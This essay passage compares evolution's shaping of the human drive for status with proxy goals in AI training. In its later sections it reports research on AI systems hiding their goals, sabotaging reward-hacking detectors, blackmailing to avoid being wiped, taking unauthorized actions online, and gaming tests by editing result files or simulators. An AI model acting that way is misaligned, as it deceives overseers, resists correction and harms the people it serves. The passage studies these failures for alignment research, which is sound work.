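The broadest evidence comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies of societies where modern contraception and medicine had little influence. The studies measured status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and measured reproduction in several ways, from the number of wives to the number of surviving children.

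The average correlation between status and reproduction was 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31), so status accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in reproduction (0.19² = 0.036). The link between rank and mating success was much stronger among males of other primate species. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report it as 0.80 on a transformed scale, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation.

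The figure was nearly the same for foragers (0.18), people who tend garden plots (0.17) and farmers with plows (0.18). It was 0.29 for herders, but that rests on just 15 results and the difference could be due to chance. The results didn't support the idea the researchers had wanted to test, that status mattered little to foragers, who are often egalitarian, and became important only with farming. The kind of status also made almost no difference. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly reports that reproductive inequality in 90 human populations hardly depended on how people got their food.

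The marriage system mattered more, as the table of estimated effects shows. Positive numbers mean that higher-status men tended to have better reproductive outcomes.

| Outcome | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives or early marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
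| Wife's age, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Selection can shape a drive through a correlation of 0.19, or even a weaker one. Suppose men whose wish for status is one standard deviation stronger than average reach a status 0.3 standard deviations higher. They would then have 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057 standard deviations more children. If men average two surviving children with a standard deviation of 1.4, that is 0.08 children, or 4 percent more. With a heritability of 0.4, and no effect on women's reproduction, the average wish for status would rise by 0.4 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.008 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, it would rise by one standard deviation in about 125 generations, or some 3,000 years.

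All of this depends on status causing the extra children, but a healthy, energetic man may hunt well and father many children whatever others think of him. Of the four measures, only political influence comes close to status itself. The effect also varied among similar societies. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, who also lived by gardening in the Amazon region, did not. The meta-analysis covered only men, so it provides no baseline for measuring how the link has changed for women.

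### Vining's reversal and Pérusse's answer

By the 1980s some researchers thought the link between status and number of children had reversed in rich countries. Daniel Vining argued in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) that people with more wealth, success or measured ability had fewer children in modern urban societies. He found the opposite only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. He complained that sociobiologists, who explain social behavior by natural selection, mostly cited that exceptional group.

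In modern societies, socially successful people do not tend to have more children, which Vining called the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. It is a serious problem for the view that people act to maximize their reproductive fitness, but not for the view that they are adaptation-executers, who act on drives that evolved because they increased fitness in the past. Successful adaptation-executers would keep doing what once led successful people to have more children, even if it no longer worked.

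Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, found no relationship between status and number of children in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Pérusse also used how often each man had sex to estimate his potential fertility, the number of conceptions he could have expected without birth control. Status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variance in this measure. Pérusse concluded that without contraception and monogamy, high-status men would still have had more children.

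This is good evidence that status still helped men find sexual partners, but the 62 percent is the highest figure, not an average. The data also depend on men's own reports of their sex lives. The estimate assumes the same encounters would have happened without contraception, although many of the women would presumably have been more cautious.

### Lifetime income in Sweden

Most studies of income and family size have used income at a single age. This can mislead, because a future surgeon may earn little at 27 and parents of small children often work less for a few years. Martin Kolk avoided the problem in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022) by adding up yearly incomes from age 20 to as late as 60 for people born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970.

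Richer men had more children in every birth year he examined. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and those in the higher groups averaged well over 2. The men born in 1940 had most of their children after 1960, when, according to Vining's account, the richer ones should have had fewer.

For women, the relationship between income and number of children changed direction. Women with very low incomes had the most children among those born in 1940 but the fewest among those born in 1960. In the 1960 group, the number of children peaked somewhat above the middle of the income range. But Kolk's main measure of income includes child allowances and parental leave pay, most of which went to mothers, so having a child directly raised a woman's income. When he counted just earnings from work, the relationship turned positive only for the youngest women.

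Much of the pattern comes from childless people, who had the lowest incomes among both men and women. A study that included only parents could miss it. For example, if rich and poor fathers both average 2.2 children, but 12 percent of rich men and 32 percent of poor men are childless, then rich men average 1.94 children and poor men 1.50, a difference of 29 percent.

Childlessness may have explained less of the fertility gap between richer and poorer men in the past. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* looked at people born between 1752 and 1879 who had married at least once. About 8.1 percent of landless men and 7.2 percent of landowners had no children. Landless fathers averaged 6.2 children and landowning fathers 6.4, and this difference explains about three-quarters of the landowners' small overall advantage. But these figures exclude men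 who never married, and poverty may have kept many men from marrying.

Education often has a different relationship to fertility than income does. Kolk notes that people with more schooling still tend to have fewer children in most rich countries, though in the Nordic countries the relationship has recently become positive for men and roughly flat for women. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that in Japan, men with a university degree were more likely to have children than men without one in all but the oldest group studied. Women with a degree were less likely to have children if they were born between 1956 and 1970, but there was no clear difference among women born from 1971 to 1975.

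Sweden may also be unusual, because it offers generous parental leave and subsidized childcare. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* found that American women with higher incomes had fewer surviving children. This held at every age at which income was measured, and for white, black and Hispanic women. Kolk nevertheless speculates in *Income and fertility* that the Swedish pattern will spread, because children may be becoming a luxury not everyone can afford.

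### Degrees, careers and rankings

In a small community, the people who admire a good hunter are also his potential allies, in-laws and partners. Modern institutions separate admiration from these benefits. A scientist can be admired worldwide by people who will never meet her, and a chess player can raise his rating without attracting a partner.

The work that earns this kind of standing also takes up the years when having children is easiest. Dutch researchers calculated in 2015 that a couple who want a 90 percent chance of having two children without fertility treatment should start trying by the time the woman is 27, or 23 if they want three. But the typical new PhD in the United States is about 31, and several years of insecure jobs may follow. Employers comparing candidates of the same seniority often favor the one who took no time off.

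Competition makes the delay worse because rank is relative. If every applicant for a job spends two more years in education, they are all two years older and none has gained an advantage over the others. Competing for status can also use up money that parents could otherwise spend on another child. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* describes academic degrees and conspicuous spending as modern replacements for hunting skill and aggression.

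These pressures affect men and women differently. *Trading off or having it all?* (Boschini, Håkanson and colleagues, 2011) found that in Sweden a successful career and a family increasingly went together for men born between 1945 and 1962. Women still faced a trade-off, but it had eased. Pregnancy and a disproportionate share of childcare interrupt women's careers, while a man's success can make him a more attractive partner.

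None of these comparisons shows that status itself changes how many children people have. Having children may lead fathers to work harder to support them and may reduce mothers' earnings. Good health or an easy temperament could help people both succeed at work and find a partner.

Lotteries avoid some of these problems because the winners are random. In a study of Swedish lottery players, winning made men more likely to marry and increased the number of children they had, but it had no detectable effect on the number women had. This suggests that part of Kolk's result for men is causal. But a lottery win brings wealth without the admiration people get for skill, so the result is better evidence about resources than about prestige.

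Governments that lengthened compulsory schooling created similar experiments. A Norwegian reform led women to have their first child later, but not to have fewer children overall. A German reform reduced the number of children women ultimately had by at least a tenth of a child for each extra year of school. Both reforms kept teenagers in school only a little longer, so neither shows the effect of ten years of university and professional training. The delay in having children is well established, but its effect on how many children people ultimately have probably depends on how late they start and how easily they can combine work with a family.

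### Whether selection made people want status

Eli Tyre, a writer on AI alignment, sees the strength of the human drive for status as a success for natural selection. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre points out that the signs of status vary enormously between cultures, yet people reliably learn the local ones. They then carry out decades-long plans to gain prestige in professions that did not exist in the ancestral environment. This pursuit of status doesn't seem to fit the example of condoms, which let people satisfy the sex drive without reproducing.

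After criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and defended a narrower claim, that selection can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal. Some people argue that selection could never have made humans want genetic fitness because it can instill only desires for things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste. Male sexual desire fits that argument well, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile still finds her attractive. The desire for status doesn't fit it, because nobody can list the sights and sounds that people want when they want status, and they even seek it on internet forums where members never see one another's faces. Tyre adds that this doesn't make AI alignment easy.

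Byrnes disagrees about what selection instilled. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and later dream of being a movie star without having a concept that connects the two desires. Byrnes suggests that the brain instead makes it rewarding to feel that other people like or admire us, and that learning extends this feeling to new situations such as online conversations. The brain can recognize another person's pleasure partly because it has a concept of its own pleasure, but no similar mechanism would work for inclusive fitness.

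The two accounts imply different responses to artificial flattery. If people want status itself, an admiring chatbot should lose its appeal once they remember that its praise doesn't affect their standing with anyone, but if they want to feel admired, it could keep its appeal. Byrnes raises the possibility that people will become addicted to flattering digital friends, which would give them the feeling of being admired without the standing, much as sucralose provides sweetness without energy.

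Tyre also worries that people might be calling this drive a success only because they define status as whatever humans turned out to want. One commenter notes that some other primates show rank through grooming, and that learning this did not make the commenter want to be groomed. Another says that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people are motivated to pursue it. Many people put great effort into improving a video game character, and it is unclear whether that counts as pursuing status or as a substitute for it.

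Even if Tyre is right, defenders of the evolution analogy can reply, as they did to Sotala's surviving motives, that they never expected proxy drives to disappear. A woman who gives up having a family to become a judge shows that selection succeeded in instilling the wish for status, but that this did little to guarantee reproduction. Tyre's example weakens the explanation that selection failed because it could work only with crude sensory triggers, but not the other explanations, such as slow feedback.

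### Measuring the change

For men, the change may be smaller than the analogy suggests. Suppose Swedish men one standard deviation above the average lifetime income have 2.1 children and those one standard deviation below have 1.6, which is roughly in line with Kolk's averages. If the number of children has a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation is 0.25 / 1.2 = 0.21, close to the average of 0.19 across the nonindustrial societies. But the nonindustrial average combines several kinds of status and reproduction, and income is a poor measure of prestige.

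A fair comparison would use the same measure of status in both settings, such as how much influence neighbors or colleagues say a person has. It would include women as well as men, and people without children, and it would count children only after everyone had finished having them. A sample of about 3,100 people would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.05.

This would still measure the effect of having status, while the analogy is about the effect of wanting it. To measure the effect of wanting status, researchers would have to ask people in their late teens how much they care about it, then count their children 30 years later. To find out whether a rise in status itself affects how many children people have, they could compare candidates who narrowly won an election or a promotion with those who narrowly lost.

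Genetic data could show whether selection is now acting against the drive for status, but so far the best evidence concerns education. In a 2017 study of Iceland, people with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling had fewer children, and the average score on an index of these variants fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Those variants may affect ability, patience or health as well as ambition, so researchers would need a separate index for the drive for status.

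## Whether AI systems trained by gradient descent acquire proxy goals

To learn whether a human drive still serves fitness, researchers have to wait decades for people to finish having children. Experiments on AI systems are much faster, and the experimenter knows exactly what training rewarded and can change one feature of the environment at a time. Such experiments have produced clear cases of proxy goals. Once developers identify a proxy, they can often remove it easily, but they find it much harder to tell whether the fix has changed anything beyond the cases they tested.

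### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained a neural network to play from screen pixels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the network couldn't memorize a route, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

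After the agent had learned to play well, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places within its reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. In training, heading right had earned exactly as much reward as heading for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

The agent still picked up many coins by accident because they lay in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, someone could easily have concluded that the agent was usually pursuing the coin.

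Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2 percent of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

The toy system that rates exits and green arrows shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose 2 percent of its training mazes have no arrow at the exit and an arrow at a dead end. The other 98 percent fit any *a* and *b* that add up to 1, so once the system has reached 0.5 for each, those mazes no longer change either value, and nothing opposes the changes from the unusual ones. With a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers *b* only from 0.5 to 0.498, and *b* takes about 575 updates to fall to 0.05. It would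 take 11 if every maze were unusual, but both numbers are small for a real training run.

Human evolution offered almost nothing like the unusual mazes, because sweet foods without energy were so rare.

Variety in training doesn't always work so quickly. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents relied on location until the region was quite large, even though location had stopped being a perfect guide at much smaller sizes. So the amount of variety a system needs differs from task to task, and developers may have to find it by experiment.

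Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal is the right one. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the reward in training would have been the same in both cases.

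The experiments used small networks in tiny environments, and the researchers deliberately built in the ambiguity, so the results can't show how often proxy goals arise. But they do show that gradient descent, like natural selection in the human case, can optimize for one thing and produce a capable system that pursues another. Objections to the human case on the grounds that brains evolved don't apply to these experiments.

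### What a model learns from cheating

Language models have extensive information about what coins are and what the models' designers want, which the CoinRun agent lacked entirely. A study at Anthropic suggests that this information can make the results of a faulty reward much worse or much better.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit with the signal for success before any test has run. They then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training of Claude, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

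At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about hiding its real goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behavior. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, says that stronger models are more vulnerable to it than weaker ones (interview summarized in Qureshi, 2026).

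MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat against the rules are often dishonest in other ways, while people who have permission to exploit a loophole are not. The reward and most of the conduct it strengthened were the same under both sets of instructions, but the conduct implied a different kind of character.

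The usual version of the evolution analogy would predict a model with the goal of passing tests, much as people crave sugar, and perhaps nothing more. The model instead learned something broader, which depended on the meaning of its actions. A faulty reward can therefore do harm beyond the behavior it rewards. But the dependence on meaning also gave the developers a simple remedy, adding a few words to a prompt, which has no equivalent in natural selection.

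The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where it could use them. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that it did by itself. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model may pass the usual tests and misbehave only when something in its instructions resembles the original training.

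### What developers can do that selection could not

Developers can vary the training data, as in the CoinRun experiments. They can also retrain a finished system, write down what they want from it and examine its internal workings. Anthropic has tried all four methods on Claude and published mixed results.

The most detailed test of retraining uses a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. Some Claude 4 models, and some from other companies, blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 out of this behavior. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

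| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A set of such cases almost three times as large | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone had surprisingly little effect, and adding reasons helped far more. The advice conversations matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the AI took no action.

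Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which look for misconduct in many kinds of situation. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in the audits, where the model trained on advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, fits the same pattern. It was trained on imitation dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

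The wrong kind of retraining can therefore do some harm, because it leaves the underlying problem in place and makes the test useless as a warning sign. It is like training the system on one maze with a misplaced arrow and then testing it only on that maze.

More encouragingly, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents invented ways to retrain a model against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But good public tests already existed for these faults, and nobody can optimize against a proxy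 goal that no test measures.

Developers can also tell a language model what they want, which is impossible with a CoinRun agent or a genome. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it also uses in training. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, which is the failure that the evolution analogy predicts.

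Writing of this kind can determine which values a model learns when the training examples fit more than one set. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their values before fine-tuning them on examples of good behavior. Two models with the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The examples fitted both sets of values, much as the training mazes were consistent with pursuing either exits or arrows.

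A model could also learn to recite its constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence against this. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although neither the documents nor the stories dealt specifically with blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and some of this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

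According to Lindsey (2026), these successes are not typical. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. When Lindsey wrote this, Anthropic had had seven months to build on Kutasov's findings. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's most obvious method also generalized poorly and the better ones took many attempts to find. Still, Lindsey's judgment is a good reason not to assume that the best experiments reflect normal practice.

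The remaining option is to inspect the system. CoinRun provides a small example. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Someone could have guessed from these estimates alone that the agent would ignore a moved coin.

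But the critic's estimates would have misled anyone using them to predict what the agent would do next. They were highest when the character was touching the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to touching the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

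Language models are harder to inspect because their parameters aren't labeled. As a shortcut, developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey expects this to work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. Being able to inspect what training produces gives developers a great advantage over natural selection, but so far they can use only part of it.

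### Alien drives or human ones

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about what causes them. Yudkowsky and Soares see the faults of recent AI systems as signs of alien drives. One of their examples is a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions even though it can explain, when asked, why this is harmful. They conclude that it understands what its makers want but is drawn to something else. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think the faults look human. People also flatter one another, cheat on tests and make threats when they are about to lose their jobs, and language models learned from human writing.

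The blackmail experiments support the second reading, at least for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some reward had accidentally encouraged it, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat, so it gave the model little guidance for acting alone with access to email. They think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. When they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more.

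If this is right, the blackmail came from a role the model had picked up from science fiction, which training had not yet replaced, rather than from a proxy drive. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, includes a similar theory, the "persona selection model", meant to explain why AI training tends to produce human-like AIs. The success of inoculation prompting also fits this explanation, since permission to cheat should affect only a system that has learned what cheating means to people.

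Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system may produce human-sounding behavior through processes very unlike a human's, as their example of predicting drunken speech was meant to show. A more serious problem for Barnett and colleagues is that a human-like system is not necessarily safe, since many humans have lied and stolen, and a few have seized whole countries.

Real incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several from that summer, in which Claude models undergoing security tests without their usual safeguards took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In three of them, the models got into real computer systems after an error in the test setup gave them internet access. Anthropic blames weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow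 task. Motivated reasoning is a familiar human failing, but the willingness to do harm could equally be that of an overzealous employee or of a system whose only goal is to finish the task.

Some researchers think good behavior in current systems is little evidence of how later systems will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had an important disagreement about how much weight to give the apparent niceness of current AIs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) published in November.

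Many faults may arise because training rewarded them, rather than from alien or human drives. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most current misalignment to poor grading of tasks whose results are hard to check. If grading rewards the appearance of success, a system will learn to produce that appearance. The essay adds that character training and inoculation prompting have not overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating.

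Christiano made the same problem central to his lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His worry carries weight partly because he helped invent the practice of training models on human feedback. Patel (2026), introducing an interview with him in *Paul Christiano*, says that repairing faulty rewards and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

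His warning is about the score itself, whereas the original lesson of the evolution analogy was about drives that departed from an exact score. A developer who learned only that lesson might watch for strange inner goals while the grader visibly rewarded bad behavior.

### Telling a proxy goal from a habit or a bad reward

Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that unintended behavior scores well on the training reward if that reward was badly chosen, but scores badly once conditions change if the system learned the wrong goal from a good reward. The agent that ran past the coin received no reward for it, whereas the claw that hovered in front of the camera received full reward. When a system misbehaves, developers should therefore first score the misbehavior with the exact reward they used in training.

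That check does not show whether the system has a goal or only a habit. A habit is a fixed response to a familiar situation, so it should stop working when the usual route is blocked, while a system with a goal will look for another route.

Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation for a small grid world. They compared how well two hypotheses explained a system's path through the grid. The first was that the system was heading for a particular square, and the second was that it was following a rule with no goal. For a system that reliably walked to where the goal had been in training, the calculation put the probability that it was pursuing a goal above 0.999. For another that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a new square, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

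With a language model, researchers would have to rely on well-chosen situations. Suppose a model has learned to copy the expected answers from visible tests into its programs, which lets them pass without solving the problem. It may copy out of habit, or it may copy because its goal is a high score. Two new situations would distinguish these possibilities. In the first, the model can see some tests but is truthfully told that different, hidden tests will determine its score. In the second, there are no answers to copy, but the model could raise its score by editing the results file, an option that never came up in training.

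| What the model has learned | When hidden tests decide the grade | When it could edit the results |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of copying visible answers | Copies them anyway and fails | Leaves the file alone |
| A goal of getting a high score | Solves the problem | Edits the file |
| The intended goal of writing working programs | Solves the problem | Leaves the file alone |

Each row lists a different pair of predicted results, so researchers need to test both situations. In the first alone, a model whose goal is a high score would look honest. Real models will probably give mixed results, and the researchers would need to vary the wording and tasks to make sure they weren't just measuring a reaction to one prompt. They would also need some evidence that the model hadn't recognized the test.

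To find the cause, researchers could then train a second copy of the model from the same starting point, with a repaired grader that gives no credit for copied answers. If the copying and the editing both disappear, the old reward caused them. If the model still edits the file even though no grader ever rewarded it for cheating, it has acquired a proxy goal in the analogy's sense, because wanting a high score and wanting working programs earned the same reward throughout its training. Redwood Research is unsure how much of the current problem would survive perfect incentives on today's training tasks, and this comparison would settle that question.

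The answer would also show developers what to fix. A bad reward requires a better grader, while a few hundred corrected examples may fix a narrow habit. If the model's goal is a high score, however, those examples would teach it only that this particular trick no longer works.

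## Whether imperfect goals become more dangerous as capability grows

Even after developers fix every fault they can find in an AI system, its goals may differ slightly from the ones they intended. How much that difference matters may depend on how capable the system becomes. Soares treats this as a separate question from whether humans are fitness maximizers. He believes the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, but he grants that this is more open to argument.

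### New options and unchanged motives

Imagine a tutoring system that has learned to want good ratings from students, while its developers want the students to learn.

| What the system can do | Good ratings, in thousands | Value to students |
|---|---|---|
| Read the textbook aloud | 3 | 2 |
| Work through examples | 6 | 5 |
| Adapt each lesson to the student | 8 | 8 |
| Leak the exam questions | 10 | −10 |

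At first the system can do only the first three things. These rank in the same order by ratings as by value, so it adapts its lessons, as it would if it cared about learning. Then someone connects it to the server that stores the exams, and it leaks the questions, though its motives haven't changed. Sucralose similarly gave people a new way to satisfy their taste for sweetness without getting the calories that sweetness used to signal.

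Many new options would do no harm. If the system had instead become able to teach in each student's first language, and this scored 9 on both scales, ratings and value would still match. They diverge only if some option has the highest ratings but a low value, the system can find and use that option, and nothing else in its goals outweighs the high ratings. A system whose only goal was student learning would ignore the exam server, much as the pure fitness-seeker in *Thou Art Godshatter* would give up fatty foods once they stopped improving its fitness.

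A partly correct goal may be enough to prevent harm while the system's options are limited. Suppose the system gives weight *w* to value and 1 − *w* to ratings. Adapting lessons then scores 8 whatever the weight, and leaking the exam scores 10 − 20*w*. Any weight on value above 10 percent prevents the leak, so even a mostly wrong goal can be safe. But suppose the system later learns to create fake student accounts, which bring in 100,000 good ratings and do as much harm as the leak. That option scores 100 − 110*w*, so preventing it requires a weight on value above about 84 percent. A mostly right goal can therefore fail when some option raises ratings far enough. The system would have less reason to create fake accounts if each extra rating added less to its score than the last.

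*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy score weighted 60 percent on true quality and 40 percent on an irrelevant feature. Three possible answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The untrained model rarely gives that answer, so the proxy looks reliable until training starts to favor the answers with the highest scores.

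### Searching through more plans

A more capable system can also compare more plans. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but scores higher on the proxy than every harmless plan. A system that compares 1,000 random plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 10 million will almost certainly find one and choose it. A "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top 1 percent of plans, would be much safer. Given 10 million plans, it would pick from the best 100,000. About 10 of those would be harmful, so its chance of picking a harmful plan would be about 1 in 10,000.

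Real proxies may be better or worse than this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the result depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Suppose a plan's value and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same spread. Then a plan that scores 20 is worth 10 on average, because half of any high score is real value, and a harder search always helps. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, the top scores consist almost entirely of error, and searching harder becomes useless. In the worst case, searching harder does harm, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls overoptimization.

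Proxies that leave something out are especially risky. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, in a model where different goods compete for resources, optimization drives whatever the proxy omits to its minimum if it converges. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including everything isn't always enough. In one example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but could still sacrifice satisfaction completely if it trades the two off differently than they do.

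Cross and colleagues also give the example of a railway junction with two switches. The AI's scores match people's for three of the four settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and if only one were bad, 1,000 random checks would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Engineers wouldn't check at random, though, and would probably start with the settings that cause crashes. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that disastrous proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

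In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system pursuing it is capable enough. In their example, a coding agent manages an energy grid with the goal of keeping outages low and getting good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could do little damage. They also prove that a system with limited capability can do better than no system at all, even with an imperfect goal, and call this "Goldilocks' Law".

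Their main result is a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion, the goal must contain at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. A language model's training text is far larger than that, though only some of it concerns what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the goal might need to be much larger, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones were out of reach.

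But the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extended version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences have more structure than that. Someone who knows that people hate blackouts can guess that they also hate floods, so the real requirement could be much smaller.

### Giving up DNA

Soares also uses extreme options to test what humans want. He asks whether people would agree to be killed immediately if their atoms were then rebuilt into something that spread their genes as widely as those atoms could. A true fitness maximizer should consider this about the best possible offer, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares says he would gladly accept a similar offer if the replacement pursued the values he would hold after ideal reflection, partly because he would expect it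 to bring him back.

Most people's refusal shows that they want things other than fitness, but it doesn't show how much they care about fitness. A devoted conservationist might also refuse to die and be replaced by a machine that protects forests. A better test would be whether people would give up their genes if they could keep everything else they value.

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist, Doomimir, says that parental love has already become less closely tied to the spread of genes, because people have more ways to help their loved ones that don't affect gene frequencies. If people could someday run their minds on computers, he sees no reason why they would keep DNA, a molecule nobody had heard of before the 19th century. Parents might then love their children as much as ever without passing on any DNA.

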